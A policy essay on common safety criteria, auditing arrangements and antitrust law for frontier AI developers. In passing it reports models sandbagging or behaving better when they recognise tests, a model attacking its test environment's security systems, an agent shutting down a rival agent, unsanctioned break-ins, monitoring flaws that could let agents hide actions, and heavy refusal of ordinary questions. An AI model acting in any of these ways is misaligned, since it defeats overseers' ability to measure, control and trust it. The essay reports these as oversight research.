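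Anyone writing a common criterion for biology would therefore have to reconcile developers' differences over who might misuse the model, how large the harm must be, what baseline testers use and what a developer must do once a model crosses the threshold. They would also have to account for developers' frequent revisions. Google added its lower level in April 2026, and Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework.

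Before agreeing on a common threshold, members could all run the same uplift study, with the same tasks and the same kind of control group, and publish their results while keeping their own thresholds. Customers and governments could then see, for example, that one company had released a model with 18 points of uplift while another had held back a model with 12. This would be weaker than a common threshold, but it would make their disagreement public.

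### What the Frontier Model Forum recommends

The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy separates tests of maximal capability, safeguards and uplift, and also classifies evaluations by method. Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks, usually scored automatically, so testers can repeat them and compare models. In red-teaming, testers attack a model as an adversary might, which is better than benchmarks for finding problems nobody had thought of. Uplift studies usually use controlled trials.

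The taxonomy also advises that testers should generally measure maximal capability after the developer has trained the model to follow instructions, because models tend to be strongest then. They should repeat safeguard tests if the developer changes the training data, gives the model a new tool or builds it into a larger system. Testers should also assume a particular adversary, such as a customer who misuses the model or a thief who has stolen it but can't afford much further training. This choice alone could lead to different results for Alder and Birch, since a customer has to get round the guardrails, while a thief may be able to remove them.

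Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* draws on interviews and workshops with experts at the member companies. Its main recommendations are:

- involve specialists in the risk at every stage, and a range of them where the science is unsettled;
- test the finished product as well as the underlying model;
- consider measuring what the system adds to existing tools such as web search;
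- word each request in several ways, because a model may refuse a question about explosive devices and answer one about homemade fireworks;
- test ordinary use as well as deliberate attacks;
- publish some of the test questions and keep the rest hidden.

The last recommendation is a compromise, because outside experts need to see a test to judge whether it is any good, but published questions can end up in the training data of later models. Hiding questions doesn't always help, though. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market of AI companies, testers and customers. When the simulated testers withheld their questions and how they weighted them, scores matched customers' satisfaction more closely on most benchmarks but less closely on a few. The simulation's designers accept that it can only suggest what to look for in real markets.

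The Forum's advice is sensible, and getting competitors to agree on it was an achievement. But neither document sets a capability threshold, a minimum effort or a pass mark, so Alder and Birch could both follow every recommendation and still disagree about whether to release the model.

### AILuminate, a shared test with published grades

MLCommons, a consortium that maintains benchmarks for the AI industry, has gone further and published grades. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) introduced version 1.0 of the consortium's safety benchmark, developed through an open process. The consortium has since moved to version 1.1, described in its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*

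The benchmark tests chatbots with prompts from twelve categories of hazard. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* reports that version 1.0 had 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test. AI models trained as judges decide which responses violate a written standard. The chatbot then gets an overall grade and one for each category.

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* sets out the grades for version 1.0. Most are relative to a reference system based on models that anyone can download. The right-hand column shows what these grades would mean if the reference system gave violating responses to 2% of prompts, a figure chosen for illustration.

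| Grade | Violating responses | If the reference rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | Above 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1%, or fewer than 12 in 12,000 |

A chatbot graded "Good" is about as safe as its competitors, so if they are unsafe, it is too. Only the top grade has a fixed standard, and errors in judging could make that grade unattainable. If the judges wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless responses, even a chatbot that gave only harmless responses would miss it. MLCommons warns that automatic grading introduces noise.

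The benchmark also covers only one prompt and one response at a time, and only harm from the content of the response, according to MLCommons. It can't show what an agent would do over several hours with access to the internet, which is how the incidents of summer 2026 happened. MLCommons is trying to broaden its coverage. Its *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* describes a benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, and work on a reliability standard for agents.

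SAFA could borrow the structure (a written standard, a secret official test and published grades), but it would need different tasks. It might also have to publish less, since detailed results on weapons could help people who want to do harm.

### Measuring reliability

Many evaluations test whether a model can do something at all, but a safeguard has to work nearly every time, and a good average can hide many failures. Suppose a model answers 97% of a set of easy questions correctly on a single try. If its errors are random, it has only an 86% chance of answering a given question correctly five times in a row. If it always fails the same 3% of questions, it will get the other 97% right every time. A test with one try per question can't distinguish these cases, so a criterion for reliability has to require several tries at each question.

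*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) proposed a stricter measure, the hardest benchmark on which a model scores 100%. The researchers had to revise existing benchmarks to use this measure, because if 2% of the official answers are wrong, nobody can tell a perfect model from one that fails 2% of the time.

For safeguards, even 100% on a few hundred questions may prove little. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p on each independent try. The chance of no failures in n tries is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

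n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

After n tries without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 100 clean tries, they can conclude only that the rate is below about 3%. At the same confidence level, showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean tries, and showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million. If one try fails, showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,750 tries instead of 3,000.

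A rule that required 3,000 tries without a failure would often reject safeguards that were better than required. If Alder and Birch both had safeguards that failed once in 3,000 tries on average, a third of the allowed rate, each would have only a 37% chance of passing, so one could easily pass and the other fail by luck. A safeguard would need a failure rate of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90% chance of passing. The rule would also have to limit retests. A safeguard that failed once in 1,000 tries on average would pass a single test only 5% of the time, but a developer that ran the whole test ten times would have a 40% chance of passing at least once.

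The formula also assumes that the tries are independent and resemble real use. Three thousand rewordings of 30 requests may give little more information than 30 independent tries. Attackers look for a weak spot and reuse it, so the failure rate they see can be far higher than in the test. A criterion for safeguards therefore needs red-teaming as well as a large random sample.

### Models that recognise a test

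A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. It may also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The 3/n rule doesn't account for either. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. Only about 30 of 3,000 trials would measure its real behaviour, and there is a 74% chance that it would misbehave in none of them. Testers would then report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, when the true rate is 1 in 100.

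Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Google has a tracked threshold for models that can find and use details of their own situation and get round basic oversight. If a model sandbags, OpenAI's framework lets testers either find a method that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit for what the model can do. A common criterion could adopt the same rule, though members would probably argue over how cautious to be.

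More realistic tests help only partly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra may respect the limits better, as OpenAI trained it to. It may also be better at recognising when it is being tested. A criterion could require testers to check for this, for instance by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use.

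### Minimum standards, grades and the pull towards the lowest

The members of a programme also have to choose between a minimum that every model must meet and a scale of grades. In September OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models would have failed a minimum of 95%, and both would have passed a minimum of 50%, in which case OpenAI would have gained nothing by improving. Grades would have shown the difference between the models. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which could be used for this.

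A grade doesn't keep a model off the market, so a programme needs a minimum standard for the gravest harms and can add grades above it. A buyer might reasonably accept a chatbot graded "Fair" on rudeness, but nobody should accept one graded "Fair" on help with biological weapons, because most of the people at risk have no say in the purchase.

Minimums may require little improvement when the members set them. Suppose four members have safeguards that block 99%, 97%, 95% and 90% of a standard set of attacks. If all four must agree, the likely minimum is 90%, which they all already meet. If three votes are enough, the minimum could be 95%, and the weakest member would have to improve. Self-interest also affects the choice of tasks, since each member has a reason to prefer tests that its own models pass.

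Anthropic faced a similar pressure even though it had no other members to satisfy. Its policy now distinguishes between what the company expects to achieve regardless of what its rivals do and stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to alone. If members based a common standard on what each was ready to promise, they would probably drop the stricter recommendations first.

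A minimum that every member already meets still stops members from slipping back under commercial pressure, and newcomers have to reach it. Members can also agree to raise it on a schedule, say from 90% this year to 95% next year and 98% the year after. A schedule is easier to accept before anyone knows whose model will fall short. Giving outside experts a vote on the criteria would further weaken members' tendency to set minimums they already meet, if they could find enough experts without ties to a developer.

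## How compliance is checked

The value of a check on a developer's promises depends on what the checkers can see and whether they can publish what they find. The table lists checkers roughly from least to most independent.

| Who checks | What they usually see | What they tend to miss | Who pays | Who can hold back the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Anything it thinks to look at | What it doesn't look for, or would rather not report | The developer | The developer |
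| A competitor | Released models, perhaps with some safeguards off | Unreleased models and internal practices | Each company pays for its own tests | Depends on the agreement |
| An invited evaluator | Models, internal documents, answers to questions | What the developer doesn't hand over | Varies; some take no fee | Often the developer |
| An evaluator inside the company | Internal systems, documents and staff | Careful concealment | Varies; some take no fee | The developer, within limits set by contract |
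| A full auditor | From a few documents up to everything, depending on the level of audit | Less at each higher level | Usually the developer | The developer may redact the public version |
| A government agency | Models before release, if the developer agrees | Practices outside the agreement | Taxpayers | Depends on the agreement |

This order is approximate because contracts vary widely. For example, Anthropic could have vetoed a review that the evaluation group METR published in October 2026, but it has waived that right for the METR researchers who now work inside the company.

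### What developers report about themselves

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and some publish unfavorable findings about them. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In one experiment behind the change, several AI agents competed in a shared workspace, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 model shut down a rival agent. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment, which may catch mistakes but does not make the assessment more independent.

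Even a candid developer can miss incidents by not searching all the relevant records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three break-ins to outside systems and disclosed them in July. In August, before METR had reported anything, gathering material for its outside review led staff to a set of transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reading the 9.2 million that a first scan had picked out, and found no other case as serious.

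Developers also choose how to explain what they find. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" that had connected its models to the internet, but later retreated from that account. Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled it better when he was challenged about the letter, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the blogger thezvi.

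### Tests by a competitor

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published the results in August. They ran the tests through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model, with some safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Claude or better in many tests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 seldom stated falsehoods in its tests for made-up answers, but refused up to 70% of the questions.

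Newer models have replaced all of these, but the exchange showed that such tests can work. A competitor has skilled staff and private tests that the other company can't have trained for. But it may exaggerate a rival's faults to win customers, or go easy on the rival in the hope of the same treatment.

Access also depends on goodwill. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms, although it said access for safety tests would continue. The contract the two companies were negotiating in autumn 2026 would make it harder to back out. Outsiders would still learn little about how either company makes decisions, because developers are especially reluctant to show their internal records to a competitor.

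### Evaluators that a developer invites

METR, a non-profit, has published much of this kind of work. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, donations fund METR and it takes no payment from developers, but they give it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies meter a model's use. METR could therefore lose access, but not fees, if it displeases a developer.

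Invited reviewers can see more than the public but still depend on what the developer shares. For a review in March 2026, METR received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a risk report, and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). Two months later, METR found that the automated AI research section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public text (METR, 2026).

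A developer that rejects common standards may still be willing to invite outsiders to assess it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta, so Meta has let METR study it, as its rivals have.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That conclusion therefore goes out of date as the models improve. The reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"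 and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version would have been too reassured. The reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they had no independent way to find what Anthropic had left out of it.

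Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. But even a rarely used veto does damage, because outsiders may never learn that a vetoed review existed. If developers veto the three damning reviews out of ten, the public sees only the seven reassuring ones.

When evaluators get wider access to a developer's internal information, their published report can be more heavily redacted. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators studied internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other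 AI developers". That worry is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers unable to check much of the reasoning. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

The access also led to a disagreement that matters for common criteria. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

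### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, with access to its systems, so they can look for problems that nobody there has thought to mention. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, tried this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers found several new flaws in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions.

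OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information, and they couldn't independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this. A shared programme would need a second visit to confirm such fixes.

Anthropic has since offered better terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block what they publish, and it can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

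METR is so far the only evaluator in Anthropic's top access tier. Members of the middle tier see less but can publish without Anthropic's permission. Members of the lower tier, which include the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Readers of an outside evaluation of Anthropic therefore need to know which tier the evaluator was in.

The company compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Unlike a bank regulator, however, METR can't require a developer to let its evaluators stay, or penalise it. Developers worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, which is one reason OpenAI's devices never left the building.

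### Full audits and the four assurance levels

A full audit combines tests and internal access with a judgement on the company as a whole. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines it as a rigorous outside review that uses non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its practices against relevant standards. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, so they stand to benefit from more auditing, but their reasons for looking beyond individual models are persuasive.

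An auditor can assess one model correctly and still miss risks elsewhere in the developer's systems. It may approve the main product without seeing an internal model that has wider permissions. The developer may add a tool or loosen a filter a week after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. Good guardrails on the public product don't help if a thief can copy the model from a badly protected training system and run it without them.

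Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can trust an audit. The costs and dates they give are loose estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Can miss | Cost and readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000; possible already |
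| 2. Moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of key systems, logs, decision records, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more; early to mid-2026 |
| 3. High | Several years; full access to all models, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps early 2027 |
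| 4. Very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year; perhaps late 2027 |

At Level 1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word. At Level 2 it relies mainly on evidence it gathers, but assumes that the areas it samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. A Level 3 conclusion is very likely to be true, but someone who expected the company to cheat at every opportunity still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high. Level 4 draws on arms control and is meant to convince even rival governments.

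Sampling limits what a Level 2 audit can catch. Suppose a developer lists 40 internal evaluations and has misreported two of them. If the auditor repeats ten at random, it has a 44% chance of picking at least one of the two (1 − (30 × 29)/(40 × 39)). Repeating 20 raises the chance to 76%. But if the developer ran a forty-first evaluation and left it off the list, the auditor could repeat all 40 and still miss it. To catch the omission, auditors need records that the developer can't easily edit, such as a full account of how it used its computing power. Such records belong mostly to Levels 3 and 4.

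Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. METR's October review fell short of Level 1 because the reviewers worked from a document, whereas a Level 1 auditor also tests the model. METR's embedded researchers at Anthropic have access closer to Level 2.

The White House accord does not specify a level of audit. One signatory could hire an auditor for a three-week test, another could give its auditor months of access and interviews, and both would have kept the promise. At these prices, cost is unlikely to stop a frontier developer from choosing the longer audit. If a developer doesn't choose it, reluctance to share secrets is a better explanation.

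An audit should also lapse when its assumptions stop holding. Under the proposal, each certificate would list the model version, safety settings and release method it covers, and a material change to any of them would suspend or downgrade the certificate until the auditor had looked again. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

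### Tests by government agencies

Government agencies can test models without a commercial interest in the results, and they may know things about weapons and foreign hackers that private testers don't. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary and gave the institute no power to stop a release.

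In 2025 government testers at CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. CAISI can also test a model without the developer's consent if anyone can download it, as it did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that year. If a developer keeps its model private and refuses to cooperate, CAISI has to wait for the public version.

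Outside tests also carry risks. Anthropic notes that Britain's AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during its cybersecurity tests. All four of Anthropic's own break-ins happened in tests that one outside partner had built. A shared programme that adds more tests of dangerous abilities therefore needs security rules for testers as well as developers.

### A simulated market with a paid evaluator

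There is little controlled evidence on how payment affects evaluators of AI, but Dave and colleagues studied a version of the question in their simulation. It covers 40 months and includes six AI companies, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Either language models or fixed rules make the decisions for the companies, the regulator and the funders, depending on the run.

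Keeping benchmarks secret usually brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction, but it had the opposite effect on three of the 13 benchmarks when language models made the decisions. On one of the three, a medical benchmark, the hidden version gave more credit for general reasoning, which the companies had worked on hardest, and less for medical knowledge. Scores rose, but the models became no more useful to the customers who needed that knowledge.

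In a smaller experiment, the evaluator operated as a business. Companies could pay to submit up to ten versions of a model and keep the best score, and paying customers got an early look at how the evaluator would score new benchmarks. Keeping the best of several scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. If a score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten tries will be about 3 points too high on average.

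In the two runs with language models, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened slightly and average safety fell slightly. The market also became a little less concentrated, whereas it became more concentrated in 30 runs with fixed rules. Two runs are too few to show more than a possible direction. The researchers also outlined a test of whether audits make companies keep voluntary safety promises, but they didn't run it, so the simulation provides no evidence on the accord's main tool.

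Dave and colleagues cite two real cases that give grounds for concern. Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before it released Llama 4. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies took their fees from the issuers of the securities they rated.

### Who should choose the auditor

Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor. This practice predates the signing. In September, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) described both companies as selecting their outside evaluators.

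The risk of losing a client can affect what an auditor reports. In an invented example, an auditor finds a serious flaw. If it reports the flaw, it has a 40% chance of losing the client and $5 million in future fees, an expected loss of $2 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 10% chance that the flaw will come out anyway and cost it $15 million in lost business, an expected loss of only $1.5 million. If an accreditation body re-examined a quarter of all audits, the chance of exposure would rise to 32.5% (10% plus a quarter of the remaining 90%), and the expected loss from keeping quiet would rise to about $4.9 million. Alternatively, a third party could assign auditors, so that the client couldn't drop them.

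| Arrangement | Expected cost of reporting the flaw | Expected cost of keeping quiet |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses freely | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| The company chooses, and an accreditor re-examines a quarter of audits | $2 million | $4.9 million |
| A third party assigns the auditor | $0 | $1.5 million |

When developers can freely choose their auditors, an auditor does better by keeping quiet, but either remedy reverses this. Accreditation without re-examination would change nothing in the table, because it wouldn't raise the auditor's chance of getting caught. With only six signatories, an accreditor could re-examine every audit.

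The arguments for letting developers choose their own auditors are mostly practical. A developer may know best who is qualified to judge its models. It will also show more to an auditor it trusts, whereas an assigned auditor might work for a rival next year. Competing auditors can try different methods while the science is still developing, and an early licensing scheme could lock in poor ones. A good reputation is also worth money to an auditor. If the $15 million in the example were $25 million, keeping quiet would cost the auditor more than reporting, even without an accreditor.

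However, reputation works only if outsiders can tell good audits from bad ones, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish results. A company could also shop around for a lenient auditor. If each of three auditors independently has a 40% chance of approving a weak set of controls, a company passes 40% of the time if it hires one at random, but 78% of the time (1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup>) if it can consult all three privately and hire the most lenient.

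Brundage and colleagues would make it harder for developers to shop around for auditors by requiring standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also want an overseer like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron scandal to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The AI overseer could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the overseer's standards. SAFA's plan to certify auditors could do part of this job, but the certifier would then be an organization founded by three of the companies that need auditing.

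Limits on how much an auditor earns from any one client are harder to apply to AI auditing. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist firm whose only clients were the six signatories, each paying equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each and exceed both limits. It could take on work outside frontier AI, or the developers could pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for progress towards such alternatives by the end of 2026, and at Level 3 they would rule out direct payment by the audited company.

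Assigning an auditor to every developer is probably too much to ask while so few auditors are qualified. A workable compromise would let each developer choose an auditor from an accredited list for a fixed term of several years. A common fund would pay the auditor, and the developer could not dismiss it early. This would preserve some trust between developer and auditor and remove most of the auditor's incentive to write a lenient report. Even without an accreditor, each signatory could name its auditor when it hires one in December and publish the fee, the assurance level and who has the right to redact.

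## What government approval changes

A list of accredited auditors, a common fund to pay them and a shared pass mark would require agreements among competitors. American antitrust law restricts such agreements even when their purpose is safety. Government approval can lower the legal risk, but how much depends on the form of approval, and a president's signature provides almost no protection.

### How the law treats agreements between competitors

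Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains the two main ways courts decide what is unreasonable. In most cases they use the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm. But if competitors agree to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, courts normally condemn the agreement without weighing its effects. Lawyers call such agreements illegal per se, and competitors can't defend them by showing that they had good motives.

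A section 1 offence requires an agreement, so a developer that decides alone to delay a model does not commit one, even if its rivals then delay theirs for their own reasons.

The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal antitrust cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general and customers can also sue, and customers who win usually collect three times their losses. A friendly administration therefore can't remove the risk just by promising not to prosecute.

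Safety is a fairly weak defence against an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) concludes that courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for a particular industry.

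A common test is easier to defend, because it can help competition by letting buyers compare models whose safety they can't easily judge themselves. The Supreme Court gave some weight to a similar argument in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), when it refused to condemn a dentists' association's limits on advertising without a fuller inquiry, partly because patients struggle to judge dentists' claims.

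But the argument works only for benefits to buyers, and people killed by a weapon that a model helped build would probably not be the developer's customers. Protecting bystanders is the best reason for a common safety standard, so the best reason is also one of the hardest to use in an antitrust case. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about frontier AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers could hardly rely on that.

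### Three agreements, from safest to riskiest

Suppose three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, supply 80% of the AI that businesses buy. A fourth, Dogwood, supplies the other 20% and has not joined their programme.

The three members run little risk by sharing their methods for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons. Each still decides what to build, when to release it and what to charge. They avoid duplicate work, and customers get results they can compare. The main danger is sharing too much. If Alder asks for a test by 1 March because it plans to launch on the 15th, Birch and Cedar learn its launch date and can adjust their own plans. An independent tester could keep such dates from the other members.

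Now suppose they agree not to release any model that completes more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks until its developer has fixed the problem. Alder's new model completes 62%, and the fix takes three months. If the model would have earned $4 billion a year, the agreement has prevented about $1 billion in sales. A court could see this as a plain restriction of output, and so illegal per se.

A scheme's design matters a great deal. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers pause work on dangerous models, and Felstead assessed four versions of the scheme.

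| Version | What developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to pause when any party's model fails | Considerable; a court may condemn it outright |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells all of them when to pause | Lower, but still real |
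| Legal requirement | Pausing when a law or regulation requires it | None |

The mutual auditor doesn't solve the problem because Birch would still have to stop work when Alder's model failed. But an independent auditor with objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason. They could compare themselves to a sports league, whose teams have to agree on rules before they can offer any product.

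Felstead also points out that a pause is more likely to hold if the companies make firm commitments, notify one another, verify compliance and punish defectors, but that these steps also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

The members could reduce the risk by issuing certificates. A model that completed 62% of the tasks would not get one, but Alder could still sell it, and customers could decide whether to buy it. Certificates are much easier to defend than a promise not to sell, but they protect the public less because some customers would buy an uncertified model anyway.

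Shutting out non-members is even riskier. Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar refuse to supply any business that also buys from Dogwood until Dogwood takes their tests. Few businesses could do without the companies that supply 80% of the market, so Dogwood would lose most of its customers even if its models were safe.

The Supreme Court considered a similar case in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961). A gas industry association tested burners and gave a seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant's burner did not get the seal, and Radiant alleged that gas companies then refused to supply gas to anyone who used the burner. It also alleged that the tests weren't objective and that its competitors had influenced them. The Court allowed the case to go ahead as a per se claim. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it limited the per se rule for such boycotts mainly to groups with market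 power or control over something competitors need. Three developers with 80% of sales would probably count as such a group.

A bank that decides on its own to buy only certified models is in a different position, because it has made no agreement with the sellers' competitors. A programme can publish its list of certified models and let each customer decide how to use it.

### What the different approvals protect against

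Public endorsement by the government has political value but doesn't give companies antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up the price of gasoline argued that government officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval by officials would not have protected the companies, because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for getting immunity. Trump's signature on the White House accord is a more open form of approval, but it doesn't change the Sherman Act either. The signatories have had little need of immunity so far, since each company sets its own standards and decides its own releases. That could change if they used their regular meetings to agree on release dates.

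Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department before acting on it, and the department responds with a business review letter. It may state that it has no present intention to sue, decline to take a position, or warn that it may sue. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter makes prosecution unlikely if the companies stick to the plan, but customers and state attorneys general can still sue, and the department can change its mind.

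Registration under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 gives more durable protection. The Act guarantees that courts will judge joint research and testing under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government are also liable only for the actual loss, so if their cooperation cost customers $100 million, they would owe $100 million instead of $300 million.

But the Act excludes agreements that restrict what members sell, so it would cover Alder, Birch and Cedar's shared tests but probably not their promise to withhold models. Felstead suggests Congress could add a narrow exception for safety pauses that are time-limited and open to review.

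SAFA might also have trouble qualifying as a standards organisation under the Act. Congress extended the Act to such organisations in 2004, but only if they use open procedures, balance the interests involved and allow appeals. A body in which three developers wrote the rules for everyone else might not meet that test. The 2004 amendments protect only the organisation, not the companies taking part in it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would need to rely on the provisions for joint ventures, which exclude restrictions on sales.

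Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 offers broader protection. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors when conditions may threaten national defence, which the Act defines widely enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve the purpose. Officials supervise the meetings and keep records, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it. A company that follows the agreement has a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including claims by customers.

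In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 to let medical suppliers coordinate to get more goods to hospitals during the pandemic. Using it for an agreement to keep AI models off the market would be much less familiar, and opponents would surely challenge the finding that the agreement was necessary. There is no sign that the accord, which Zuckerberg drafted privately, went through this procedure.

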